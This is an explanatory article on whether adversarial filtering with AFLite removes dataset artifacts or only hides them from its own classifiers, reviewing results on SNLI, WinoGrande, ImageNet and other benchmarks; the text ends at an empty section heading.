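# Does adversarial filtering remove dataset artifacts or only hide them? AFLite and WinoGrande

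## What dataset artifacts are and how AFLite filters them

Machine learning researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are datasets of questions with known answers. A model's accuracy on a benchmark is informative only if the model reached its answers by doing the task. Many datasets contain artifacts, also called spurious cues or shortcuts, which are unintended patterns that let a model predict the answer without doing the task. Adversarial filtering is meant to remove them automatically. Dataset builders choose a model, find the examples whose answers it predicts too easily, and delete or replace those examples, assuming that artifacts explain most of the easy predictions.

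AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", is a version of adversarial filtering that only deletes examples. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington introduced it in 2019 to build WinoGrande, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, and applied it to several older datasets a year later. They argued that it removes artifacts, including ones people haven't noticed. Researchers have disputed since then whether it removes artifacts or only hides them from one kind of detector.

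### Artifacts and partial-input baselines

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral toward it. SNLI, the Stanford dataset for this task, has about 550,000 such pairs. Its makers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. A worker who has to contradict a caption about people doing something can write that nobody is doing it. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that 99.7% of the SNLI training hypotheses containing "Nobody" are labeled contradiction. A model that has learned this association can label those pairs without reading the premise. For "Cats", the figure is 93.4%, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

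Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "annotation artifacts" for such patterns in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. They stress that an artifact does not make any single example wrong. A hypothesis containing "nobody" may be a valid contradiction, but across the dataset the word appears almost only under that label.

To measure how much such patterns reveal about the labels in total, researchers use a partial-input baseline. They train a model on only part of each example, too little to do the task, and check whether it beats chance. For inference data, they usually withhold the premise. Gururangan and colleagues gave only the hypotheses to fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only which words and word pairs occur in a text. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common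 label. No single word accounts for this, since even the most telling words are fairly rare. The classifier combines many clues, both weak and strong.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural version of the same test on ten datasets. Their model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, including SNLI, where it scored 69.0%. They caution that on one dataset the model correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient" without any context, which it could have done from ordinary knowledge of what experts and campaigns are. A partial-input score above chance is therefore strong evidence of an artifact but not quite proof of one.

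Artifacts also appear in datasets that crowd workers didn't write. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on inference data written by language models. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined the current two-answer version of TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. They gave a simple classifier six surface features of each answer, related to negation, hedging and length, but not the question. It told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation was again the strongest cue.

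### From swapping answers to deleting examples

The first adversarial filter replaced wrong answers that were too easy to spot. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) used it to build *SWAG*, a multiple-choice test in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a video caption. One ending was real, and the wrong ones came from a language model, which wrote 1,023 candidates for every caption. In each round, the team trained a group of small classifiers on stylistic features, such as length and word choice, using 80% of the data. In the other 20%, they replaced wrong endings that the classifiers easily told apart from the real one with wrong endings that the classifiers confused with it. They repeated this until the classifiers did little better than chance.

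Google's language model BERT soon scored over 86% on SWAG. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the endings alone, without the captions, and it still scored 74.8%. The machine-written endings therefore contained cues that the small classifiers had missed. The team built SWAG's successor, also called HellaSwag, by the same swapping procedure, using a large version of BERT to filter and OpenAI's GPT to write the wrong endings.

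Swapping needs a constant supply of machine-written text, and a model can learn to use the difference between machine and human prose as a cue. It also requires retraining the filtering model in every round, which takes a lot of computation if that model is BERT. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced AFLite in *WINOGRANDE* and gave these problems as reasons for its different design. AFLite discards part of a dataset that people have already written and labelled, without generating or rewriting any text.

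### The algorithm step by step

The settings below are those that Sakaguchi and colleagues used for WinoGrande, where each item has two possible answers.

1. Train the adversary model, the network whose representations the filter will use. The team tuned RoBERTa, an improved variant of BERT, on 6,000 of their 53,000 items and then discarded those 6,000 for good. Discarding them is a sensible precaution, because a network's representation of an item it has trained on may simply encode the memorised answer.
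2. Compute an embedding for each of the remaining 47,000 items, that is, the list of numbers by which the tuned network represents it. The embeddings stay fixed from here on, and this is what makes the method "lightweight".
3. Draw 10,000 items at random and train a logistic regression on them. This is a linear classifier: it multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and picks an answer according to the total. Let it predict the answers to all the items outside the 10,000. Do this 64 times with fresh random draws.
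4. Give every item a predictability score: of the classifiers that did not train on the item, the share that predicted its label correctly.
5. Delete the 500 items with the highest scores, but only items that score at least 0.75.
6. Go back to step 3 with what is left. Stop once fewer than 500 items reach the threshold in a round, or once the dataset has shrunk to the 10,000 items that a classifier needs for training.

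In the first round each classifier leaves out 37,000 of the 47,000 items, so over 64 draws a typical item gets about 50 predictions from classifiers that have not trained on it. If 40 of the 50 are correct, the item's score is 40/50 = 0.80. That is above 0.75, so AFLite deletes the item in this round if its score is also among the 500 highest. Otherwise the item stays in, and the next round's classifiers give it a new score. An item with 35 correct predictions out of 50 scores 0.70, so it stays in for this round.

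The scores get noisier as the dataset shrinks. Each classifier still trains on 10,000 items, so when 12,500 remain, it makes predictions for only the fifth it didn't train on, and each item gets about 13 predictions instead of 50. Chance then has more effect on whether an item's score falls above or below the threshold.

Retraining in every round matters because removing one artifact can create another, as Gururangan and colleagues pointed out before AFLite existed. The word "no", for example, is another sign of contradiction in SNLI. If someone deletes every contradiction that contains it, the word remains in neutral and entailed hypotheses but not in contradictions, which is a new artifact. A filter that scored the data only once would leave that artifact in place. AFLite's next set of classifiers can detect the reversed association, if the embeddings express it in a form that a linear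 classifier can use, and AFLite can then delete examples on that basis too.

The score does not distinguish good reasons for predictability from bad ones. The adversary model has trained on the task itself, so its embeddings may reflect some of the intended skill. Gururangan and colleagues remark, about another of SNLI's telltale words, that a dog really is an animal, and a model that has learned this will predict some entailments easily for a legitimate reason. Namjoo and colleagues also object that the embeddings are opaque. Their own filter uses a few readable features, which they can choose so that none of them encodes whether an answer is true.

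### The formal objective

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, supplied the theory that the WinoGrande paper had left out. Let D be the full dataset, Φ the fixed features (here the embeddings) and M a family of classifiers (here the linear ones). For any subset S of D, they define the *representation bias* R(Φ, S, M) as the best accuracy that classifiers from M can reach on examples they have not trained on, with only Φ to go by. To turn this into something they can calculate, they express it as an average. Pick a random test part T of S, train a classifier from M on the rest, measure its accuracy on T, and average over all the ways of picking T:

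R(Φ, S, M) = average over T of [accuracy on T of a classifier trained on S without T]

The ideal filter, which they call AFOPT, would find the subset S with at least n examples for which R is smallest.

Even for a single S, there are too many possible test parts to average over them all. Le Bras and colleagues avoid this by regrouping the sum by example. Each example gets a predictability score, which is how often classifiers predict it correctly when it falls in the test part. If all the test parts have the same size, the average accuracy over test parts equals the mean predictability score of the examples in S. Representation bias is therefore this mean, and a few dozen random splits are enough to estimate the scores.

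Finding the best S is harder, and regrouping does not help. A dataset of 47,000 items has 2 to the power of 47,000 subsets, a number with more than 14,000 digits. AFLite therefore works greedily, removing the most predictable items at each step and never restoring them. This only approximates the ideal because an item's score depends on which other items are present. If a thousand items share a cue, each one helps the classifiers learn it and so makes the others more predictable. Deleting half of them might make the cue too rare to learn, so the other half could stay, but a greedy filter that removes items in large slices may discard most of the thousand before the scores fall. Le Bras and colleagues note that a filter could look ahead by retraining without a candidate slice to see how its removal changes the remaining scores. They judged that AFLite worked well enough without this extra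 computation, and left a comparison with other search strategies to future work.

AFLite also departs from the ideal by stopping early, because a larger dataset is more useful. Items scoring just under the 0.75 threshold stay in, though chance on a two-answer question is only 0.5. The same linear classifiers, using the same embeddings, can therefore still do better than chance on the filtered set.

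### A test with planted cues

Nobody has a full list of the artifacts in a real dataset, so Le Bras and colleagues first tried AFLite on artificial data in which they had planted an artifact. They placed points on a plane in two concentric rings and labeled each point by its ring. No straight line separates the rings, so the task requires a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, such as a support vector machine with a radial kernel, rather than a linear one. The team then gave every point extra features. For 75% of the points in each class, these features were cues to the label, drawn from a different normal distribution for each class. For the other 25%, they were noise. With the cues, a linear classifier could label most points correctly without using their positions.

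They did this at four distances between the rings, and also flipped some labels at the widest distance to make the data harder. AFLite trained 128 classifiers per round, each on 100 points, and deleted one point at a time, using the usual threshold of 0.75.

| Separation of the rings | Logistic regression, before and after filtering | Nonlinear classifier, before and after filtering |
|---|---|---|
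| 0.8 (widest) | 83.5% → 50.7% | 97.0% → 90.7% |
| 0.7 | 74.3% → 52.4% | 89.9% → 82.5% |
| 0.6 | 74.3% → 53.1% | 87.6% → 77.8% |
| 0.4 (narrowest) | 75.4% → 53.4% | 83.8% → 70.7% |

At the widest separation, logistic regression fell to 50.7%, about chance, while the nonlinear classifier lost only six points and still got about 90% of answers right. As hoped, the filter removed the shortcut and left the task intact. The result is less clear at the narrowest separation, where the nonlinear classifier fell from 83.8% to 70.7%. Some drop was likely because it had also been using the shortcut, but the filter may also have left a harder mix of points, and the accuracies alone can't separate the two explanations.

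The experiment does not show how far the result carries over to real data. The planted cues were among the features that AFLite used for filtering, and a linear classifier could use them. The headline drop is also in the accuracy of logistic regression, a linear classifier like those that AFLite uses to choose what to delete. The experiment therefore establishes that AFLite meets its stated objective, but it does not test cues that are missing from the features or present in a form that linear classifiers cannot detect.

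The rings are a pattern of the latter sort. They predict the label very well, but logistic regression cannot use them, and enough of the pattern survived filtering to support 90.7% accuracy. That was a success here because the rings were the task, but an artifact with the same geometry would have survived just as well.

### Removed or hidden

Claims about AFLite vary in strength. In their abstract, Le Bras and colleagues say that it is "broadly applicable for reduction of measurable dataset biases", and their formal goal is a subset that is "maximally resilient to the features uncovered by Φ". Both phrases limit the claim to a chosen set of features. Elsewhere they make the stronger claim that earlier methods could only target biases a researcher had thought of, whereas AFLite can remove examples with "previously *unknown* spurious biases". Sakaguchi and colleagues write that AFLite "successfully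 reduces the spurious correlation in the dataset", without specifying who or what would detect the correlation.

An artifact has been *removed* if no model can use it in the filtered set. It is *hidden* if the filter's own features and classifiers no longer detect it but some other model still can. AFLite's stopping rule depends only on what its own classifiers detect, so it can't show that an artifact is unusable by all models, including future ones. Four other kinds of test provide evidence on whether artifacts have been removed.

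Partial-input baselines are the most direct test for remaining artifacts. If a model that receives only the hypotheses of a filtered inference dataset still beats chance, the hypotheses still contain cues to the labels. The equivalent for WinoGrande is to show a model only the few words around the blank it has to fill. A chance-level score is weaker evidence that the artifacts are gone, because a cue may lie in the relation between the two parts of an example. In SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, against 0.2% of the others, a difference that a hypothesis-only model cannot detect because it does not receive the premise.

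Researchers can also train other models on the filtered set, especially models stronger than the adversary. If the examples are hard only for the adversary and similar models, the filter has found those models' weaknesses rather than a general property of the data. But a high score from a stronger model is ambiguous, because the model may be exploiting a cue the filter missed or may be better at the task.

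Transfer helps to tell these apart. Researchers can train one model on the filtered data and another on the original, then compare them on an out-of-distribution test set, one that other people collected in a different way, where the artifacts of the training data are less likely to help. A fair comparison also requires a third model, trained on a random subset of the original the same size as the filtered set, because shrinking a dataset has its own effects. The outside test may have artifacts too, as Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge.

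In the last kind of test, researchers rewrite an example so that the right answer changes but most of the wording does not, or build the whole dataset from such pairs. The original Winograd problems are twin sentences of this sort. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy, and changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. A model that relies only on the words the twins share must give the same answer to both, so it gets exactly one right. The changed word can still give away the answer, though. In another pair that Sakaguchi and colleagues quote, one sentence is "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", and its twin has "meaty" instead of "predators". A model needs to know only that "predators" goes with "lions".

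## The Stanford inference dataset and other benchmarks after filtering

### Transfer from filtered SNLI

The best evidence that AFLite removes artifacts comes from transfer tests. Le Bras and colleagues used embeddings from RoBERTa-large to cut SNLI's 550,000 training pairs to 182,000. They trained one RoBERTa model on the filtered pairs, one on the full set and one on a random sample of 182,000 pairs, then tested all three on inference datasets built independently of SNLI. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

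One of these tests, HANS, targets models that answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer thanked the judge". In the lexical overlap part of HANS, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, in any order. In the subsequence part, it copies an unbroken run of words, and in the constituent part, it copies a complete phrase or clause. The table also includes the world knowledge category of the handwritten NLI Diagnostics set and two "stress tests", one for semantic competence and one for tolerance of typos. The figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds.

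| Test | All 550,000 pairs | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 88.4% ± 2.2 | 56.6% ± 14.7 | 94.1% ± 3.5 |
| HANS, subsequence | 28.2% ± 3.4 | 19.6% ± 5.6 | 46.3% ± 6.0 |
| HANS, constituent | 21.7% ± 7.1 | 13.8% ± 2.9 | 38.5% ± 15.2 |
| World knowledge | 51.8% ± 1.6 | 56.4% ± 0.8 | 53.9% ± 1.6 |
| Semantic competence | 77.9% ± 2.5 | 68.4% ± 3.0 | 79.1% ± 1.0 |
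| Typos | 79.8% ± 0.8 | 78.6% ± 0.4 | 79.5% ± 0.4 |

The filtered model beat both others on every part of HANS, and the subsequence gain is well beyond the variation between runs. The constituent gain is less certain because the filtered model's runs varied by 15 points.

Almost all of the filtered model's improvement in transfer over the full-data model was on HANS. Its average lead on the seven other measures was less than 0.1 points, though matching the full dataset with a third of the examples is still useful. The filtered model was slightly ahead on logic and word meaning but behind on predicate-argument structure, meaning who did what to whom (69.9% against 72.6%), and on resisting irrelevant additions (72.0% against 73.5%). On world knowledge, the model trained on the random subset scored highest.

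The HANS scores also have a weakness. Le Bras and colleagues counted only the cases where the right answer is "not entailment", so a model that had become less likely to answer "entailment" in general would score higher. The filter may have encouraged this, because they note in their appendix that the filtered set contains many more neutral examples, as opposed to contradictions, and HANS accepts "neutral" as a correct answer in these cases. Scores on the entailed half of HANS would show whether the model had learned to distinguish entailment from non-entailment. But Le Bras and colleagues also observe that the deleted pairs have more word overlap than the kept ones. One deleted pair has the hypothesis "A man smiles" and a premise about a man in a green apron who smiles behind a food stand. Pairs like this can teach a model the overlap shortcut, so deleting them is a plausible reason for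 the gain.

Training first on the filtered data also led to higher scores on Adversarial NLI, a dataset for which people wrote hypotheses to fool a model in three successive rounds. After further training on each round's examples, the model first trained on filtered SNLI scored 65.1% on round one, against 58.5% for the model first trained on full SNLI. Its lead was smaller in rounds two and three, at 0.8 and 2.7 points. Le Bras and colleagues did not repeat these runs with different seeds or test a model first trained on a random subset of SNLI.

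A model may learn more from hard examples, so even a solid gain in transfer would not prove that removing artifacts caused it. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa on the third of SNLI examples on which its confidence in the correct label had varied most during an earlier training run. The model scored 63.5% on NLI Diagnostics, compared with 61.8% after training on all of SNLI and 60.4% after training on a random third. The selection rule used no information about artifacts, though it may have incidentally avoided some.

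### What the stricter filter left behind

To make SNLI a harder benchmark, Le Bras and colleagues ran the filter further, until 92,000 training pairs remained, and tested models on equally filtered data. They did this with three adversary models, the weakest of which was ESIM, a pre-BERT inference network that used GloVe word vectors.

| | Original SNLI | Filtered with ESIM and GloVe | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
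|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 550,000 | 138,000 | 109,000 | 92,000 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 53.6% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| Word associations only | 54.5% | 41.1% | 41.5% | 41.9% |
| Human agreement | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell 30 points after filtering. The smaller dataset accounts for only a few of those points, since the model still scored 88.3% with 92,000 randomly chosen pairs. Before filtering, RoBERTa agreed with SNLI's labels more often than individual annotators did, but afterwards it was 15 points behind them.

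The hypothesis-only score fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so the filter clearly weakened the cues in the hypotheses. How much of the remaining score comes from cues depends on the mix of labels. If the three labels were equally common, guessing would score 33%, and 48.5% would mean that substantial cues remained. If 42% of the filtered pairs were neutral, cues would explain about six points, and if 48% were neutral, a model could reach roughly the same score by always answering "neutral". Le Bras and colleagues say that neutral examples became more common but do not give the proportions, so 48.5% may reflect surviving cues, a new label imbalance or both. A hypothesis-only BERT scored almost the same, 48.4%, as it would if both models always guessed the most common label. But the two were also within half a point of each other before filtering, so this agreement doesn't show that they did.

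A model can exploit this kind of label imbalance. The imbalance is easier to correct than a hidden cue because dataset builders can fix the label proportions while they filter.

The other two language datasets followed the same pattern. With RoBERTa as the adversary, its own accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.2% on MultiNLI, which extends the inference task to many genres of text, and from 93.7% to 77.7% on QNLI, where a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. QNLI's partial-input baseline, which receives the sentence but not the question, fell only from 63.9% to 59.4%. The task has two labels, so if they stayed balanced, the baseline kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

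Two later experiments avoid the label problem. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) used AFLite to cut a collection of tweets to a third of its size while keeping the proportions of toxic and non-toxic tweets fixed. They already knew of one shortcut in the data, because annotators had labelled most tweets with swear words toxic, although people also swear in friendly conversation. The correlation between swear words and the toxic label was 0.672 in the full data, 0.668 in a random third and 0.602 in the filtered third. Models trained on the filtered tweets wrongly flagged 68% of the harmless tweets that contained swear words, about the same as with the random third (67%) and no better than with the full data (65%). These false alarms are better evidence than the correlation, which should not fall to zero because swear words are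 partly legitimate evidence of toxicity, though errors in the test labels add some noise to the false alarm rates.

Namjoo and colleagues tried AFLite on TruthfulQA in 2026. They deleted whole questions, each with one true and one false answer, so the labels stayed exactly balanced. They then checked how well their six surface features could still separate true answers from false ones. Their measure was the probability that a classifier ranks a random true answer above a random false one, which is 0.5 if the features carry no information. With 476 of the 790 questions left, it was 0.715 after random deletion and 0.603 after AFLite. AFLite had therefore removed about half of the detectable signal, and because the labels were balanced, the rest must come from cues in the answers themselves. The team's own filter lowered the figure to 0.528, but it had an advantage because it uses the same six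 features as the check.

### Stronger and weaker adversaries

The SNLI results give some evidence that filtering makes a dataset harder for other models too, not just for the adversary used to filter it. Filtering with ESIM and GloVe lowered RoBERTa's score by 13.7 points, although RoBERTa is a much stronger model with a different design. The weak adversary had therefore removed many examples that were easy for both models.

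RoBERTa scored 78.9% on the set filtered with the older, weaker network, against 62.6% on the one filtered with its own embeddings. The 16-point difference may come from RoBERTa's greater skill at inference, or from subtler cues that the older network could not represent. Hypothesis-only RoBERTa did five points better on the weakly filtered set, which suggests that some of the difference comes from cues in the hypotheses, though a different label mix could also contribute. Annotators agreed with the labels 4.5 points more often on that set, so it was probably also easier for legitimate reasons. The rest of the difference could come from skill, or from cues in the relation between premise and hypothesis. The word-association baseline scored about 41% whichever adversary did the filtering. Stronger adversaries therefore seem to remove few additional simple word cues, but they do seem to remove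 something more complicated, which may or may not be an artifact.

Le Bras and colleagues also tested a shortcut version of the algorithm, which uses a single model to delete the most predictable examples in one pass. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the resulting dataset, compared with 62.6% on a dataset of the same size produced by the full procedure. They conclude that the repeated rounds are necessary. The comparison shows that the rounds make the data harder for RoBERTa, but the data could be harder without containing fewer artifacts.

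Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran the most thorough study of the choice of adversary. They used 18 models, from a tiny BERT-style network to versions of Microsoft's DeBERTa with over a billion parameters, on SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of commonsense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They changed AFLite because they wanted to filter only the evaluation data. In each round, linear classifiers train only on the training set, which AFLite filters as usual. The same classifiers then predict the labels of the evaluation examples, and the algorithm removes every evaluation example that scores at least 0.75, with no limit per round. The team then tested all 18 models, each trained on the unfiltered training data, on every filtered evaluation set.

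Stronger adversaries produced harder sets for nearly all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the original MultiNLI evaluation data, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary, the large version of DeBERTa v3. Scores on the commonsense tests fell less, and most models stayed far above chance even with the strongest adversary. Phang and colleagues suggest that the models had not yet mastered those tests, so the classifiers could easily predict fewer examples.

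The filtered sets were poor at ranking models. The order changed, sometimes drastically, with the model used for filtering. Nearly every model fell several places when the set had been filtered with its own pretrained version, and none rose. This penalty is partly built into the procedure, which keeps the examples that classifiers using the filtering model's embeddings get wrong. A leaderboard filtered with RoBERTa would understate RoBERTa's performance relative to its competitors.

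Phang and colleagues offer a milder explanation for the rest of the instability. On the two inference datasets, the strongest adversaries pushed all the models' scores into a range of roughly 35% to 45%, where a few answers can change a model's rank. They considered a mixture of adversaries, which might penalize models more fairly but would take much more computation. They also acknowledge testing mostly one broad type of network and no large text generators such as GPT-3. In a workshop abstract with the same title, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) advise researchers to "tread carefully" when building evaluation sets adversarially.

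### Ambiguous and mislabelled examples

The drop in human agreement suggests that filtered data may also be difficult because some of the examples AFLite keeps have doubtful labels. If a worker mistakenly marks an entailed pair as a contradiction, good classifiers will predict "entailment", and AFLite will count each of those predictions as an error. The pair's predictability score will be near zero, so the filter will keep it through every round.

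Phang and colleagues checked this using the labels from five annotators for each evaluation pair in SNLI and MultiNLI. Average agreement was about 88% on both datasets before filtering. It was 73% among the pairs that remained after filtering with the strongest adversary, and about 90% among the pairs deleted in the first round. With few exceptions, agreement among the remaining pairs fell as the adversary got stronger. Pairs qualified for either dataset only if at least three of the five annotators chose the same label, so agreement on a pair cannot fall below 60%. With an average of 73%, at most a third of the remaining pairs can have had unanimous labels.

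Low agreement does not always mean a wrong label. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the surviving pairs were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They cite earlier research finding that people often disagree about inference for good reasons. They suggest collecting more labels for such pairs and testing whether a model can predict the spread of human answers. Scoring a model against a single majority label is a poor way to use these pairs.

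Le Bras and colleagues print examples of the pairs their filter kept and deleted. One kept pair has the premise "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" and the hypothesis "A man giving a speech", labelled neutral. They describe the kept pairs as having more nuanced meanings. That is fair, since a man at a podium may only be making an announcement, but many readers would choose "entailment", and a model that did so would be marked wrong. One deleted pair describes a little girl with a hat, and its hypothesis is that the girl is wearing a hat. This pair is easy because the inference itself is easy. Le Bras and colleagues concede that their method may delete "genuinely easy examples" as well as those with artifacts, and suggest that future filters should try to keep human performance unchanged.

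Swayamdipta and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on AFLite, estimated how many SNLI labels are suspect. They deliberately flipped some labels in another dataset and found that RoBERTa's confidence in those labels stayed low throughout training. A detector that used only this confidence then flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's roughly 500,000 training pairs. Two of the researchers relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged pairs without seeing the original labels. They judged 76% of the flagged pairs to be mislabelled or ambiguous, against 4% of the others, which is a large difference even for a small sample.

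They did not measure how many of the flagged pairs AFLite keeps. If it kept them all, they would make up about 16% of the 92,000 pairs left after filtering, compared with 3% of the original dataset. Even that would not explain all of RoBERTa's 30-point fall, though less extreme cases of doubtful labelling would account for more of it.

Other researchers have used the same property to look for bad labels. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (2022) describes AFPLite, a variant that assumes examples with flipped labels will be hard for linear classifiers on RoBERTa embeddings. AFPLite may therefore treat an example as noise when AFLite treats it as valuable. *DQI* (2020) scores examples with an automatic quality index that has 133 terms. By that index, AFLite should have deleted 47% of the SNLI examples it kept and kept 25% of those it deleted. The index is not a human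 judgement, so this is weaker evidence than the annotators' disagreement.

In an artificial experiment with rings of points, Le Bras and colleagues found that AFLite removed most of the points whose labels they had flipped. But AFLite deletes a point only if its classifiers predict the point's assigned label, so the planted cues must have agreed with the flipped labels. A crowd worker's careless mistake will often have no cue that makes the wrong label predictable.

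### Images, question answering and handwritten digits

Transfer looks less favourable outside language inference. Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, down to 40% of its size, using features from the image classifier EfficientNet-B7. The filter kept more varied pictures, such as a monarch butterfly's cocoon and chickadees in unusual poses. The classifier scored 84.4% on the original ImageNet but 63.5% when both the training and validation images were filtered. It scored 78.8% when trained on a random 40% of the images.

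Le Bras and colleagues tested transfer on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be hard for image classifiers. EfficientNet-B7 scored 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet, 8.5% with the random 40% and 10.4% with the filtered 40%. The filtered images were slightly better for training than the random ones, but discarding 60% of the data lowered accuracy far more than filtering raised it. They attribute the difference from SNLI partly to pretraining. RoBERTa had already learned from a huge amount of other text before training on inference data, whereas the image models started from nothing and needed the examples. ImageNet also has many more categories.

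Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, compared filtering with other ways of changing the training data on three tasks. For inference, they also report better transfer after filtering, but their scores for the full and filtered data match those of Le Bras and colleagues to the decimal in nine of ten columns, so these results should not count as an independent replication.

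Their question-answering experiment used Natural Questions, where a model must find the answer to a question in a passage. AFLite works only for classification, so they substituted a related method. They split the data into ten parts and, for each part, trained a model on the other nine and had it guess the answers from the passages without seeing the questions. They kept the 10% of examples where the guesses were worst. A BERT model trained on these examples averaged 21.4% exact-match accuracy on six outside datasets, against 32.9% for a model trained on everything. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on a random 10%, so the smaller dataset may explain much of the loss.

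In the experiment on handwritten digits, Gokhale and colleagues used AFLite itself. They trained on 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of black-and-white digits, and tested on coloured digits, synthetic digits and photographs of house numbers. Average accuracy on these tests fell from 46.0% to 33.7% after filtering. To control for the size of the training set, they also compared filtered and random selections of equal size, and the random selections transferred better.

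The choice of tests probably explains part of the contrast with SNLI. HANS tests for reliance on word overlap, a shortcut that models can learn from SNLI, so deleting high-overlap pairs can help directly. Coloured digits and house numbers differ from MNIST mainly in appearance, and a model trained on many ordinary examples of each digit is likely to classify them more accurately. Gokhale and colleagues illustrate the harm filtering can do with artificial data, in which AFLite deleted two clusters of biased points but also thinned out other regions that the model needed to learn from.

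## WinoGrande and HellaSwag retested

Sakaguchi and colleagues designed AFLite for WinoGrande, a collection of Winograd problems like the one about the trophy and the suitcase. The problems come in pairs of sentences that differ by a word that changes the answer, so a clue that doesn't depend on that word gives the wrong answer for one sentence in each pair.

The twins do not protect against associations with the changed word itself. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the original Winograd challenge in 2010, and its creators tried to rule out such associations by hand. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the problems, managed only about three pairs an hour. The standard test set has 273 sentences, and later researchers judged that 37 of them could be solved by association. In one, a tree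 crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. The word "repaired" is associated more with roofs than with trees. By 2019, language models scored about 90% on the set.

### Building WinoGrande

To get far more problems than experts could write, Sakaguchi and colleagues paid crowd workers 40 cents for each pair of twins. Each pair had to use a word from a randomly chosen how-to article, which kept the topics varied, and the twins had to share at least 70% of their words. Three other workers then checked each question. A question passed only if most of them chose the intended answer, they agreed it was unambiguous, and the few words around the pronoun did not give the answer away. The workers wrote 77,000 questions, and about 53,000 passed.

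The team used 6,000 of these to train the adversary model, and AFLite cut the other 47,000 to 12,282. They split the remaining questions into 9,248 training questions, 1,767 test questions and a development set of 1,267, whose answers are public. They also released about 31,700 of the deleted questions as extra training data.

In one pair that AFLite deleted, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones "because he was very weak" (or "strong"). Sakaguchi and colleagues point out that a model can solve it by matching the negative word to the person described less favourably. But someone who knows that weak climbers stay on easy walls will give the same answer, so it isn't clear that the pair was defective. Matching good words with good words does not help with a pair that AFLite kept, in which Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less (or more)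 time to get ready for school.

To measure the filter's effect, the team compared the embeddings of questions whose answer is the first option with those whose answer is the second. They reduced each embedding to its position along the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two groups, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 2.53 before filtering and 0.12 after AFLite. Random deletion left it at 2.51, and a filter based on how strongly individual words are associated with each answer lowered it only to 2.42.

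The drop is large, but the team measured it along only one direction in the same embeddings that AFLite used to choose which examples to delete. A cue that those embeddings don't express would not affect the figure.

Sakaguchi and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on the embeddings, training BERT and RoBERTa on only the words around the blank, such as "because the ___ is too large". BERT scored 51.9% on the filtered test set and RoBERTa 50.0%, so those words contain almost no usable cue. AFLite may not be the reason, though, because human checkers had already thrown out questions that could be answered this way. The paper has no corresponding score for the unfiltered questions.

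### Training on the filtered questions alone

RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test set, compared with 94.0% for people. It had trained on all 40,938 available questions, most of which AFLite had removed. According to a footnote, RoBERTa did no better than chance when it trained only on the 9,248 questions that AFLite kept.

The obvious explanation is that 9,248 questions are too few, but the team's other results count against it.

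| Training questions | RoBERTa's test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 640 from the full set | 58.6% |
| 2,558 from the full set | 67.6% |
| 10,234 from the full set | 74.7% |
| All 40,938 | 79.1% |
| 9,248 filtered questions only | about 50% |

RoBERTa reached 67.6% after training on about a quarter as many ordinary questions. It must therefore learn something from the deleted questions that also works on the filtered test. If that is a shortcut, AFLite has hidden it rather than removed it, and the shortcut must involve more of the sentence than the words around the blank.

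It could equally be part of the task. AFLite keeps the questions that its classifiers tend to get wrong, and a model may need easier ones to start learning. RoBERTa also transferred well after training on WinoGrande, scoring 90.1% on the original Winograd challenge and 84.4% on COPA, which tests cause and effect in a different format. Sakaguchi and colleagues warn that these gains may partly reflect biases in the older datasets. They did not compare transfer from the filtered questions with transfer from a random sample of the same size, which was the most informative comparison for SNLI.

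### Scoring twins as pairs

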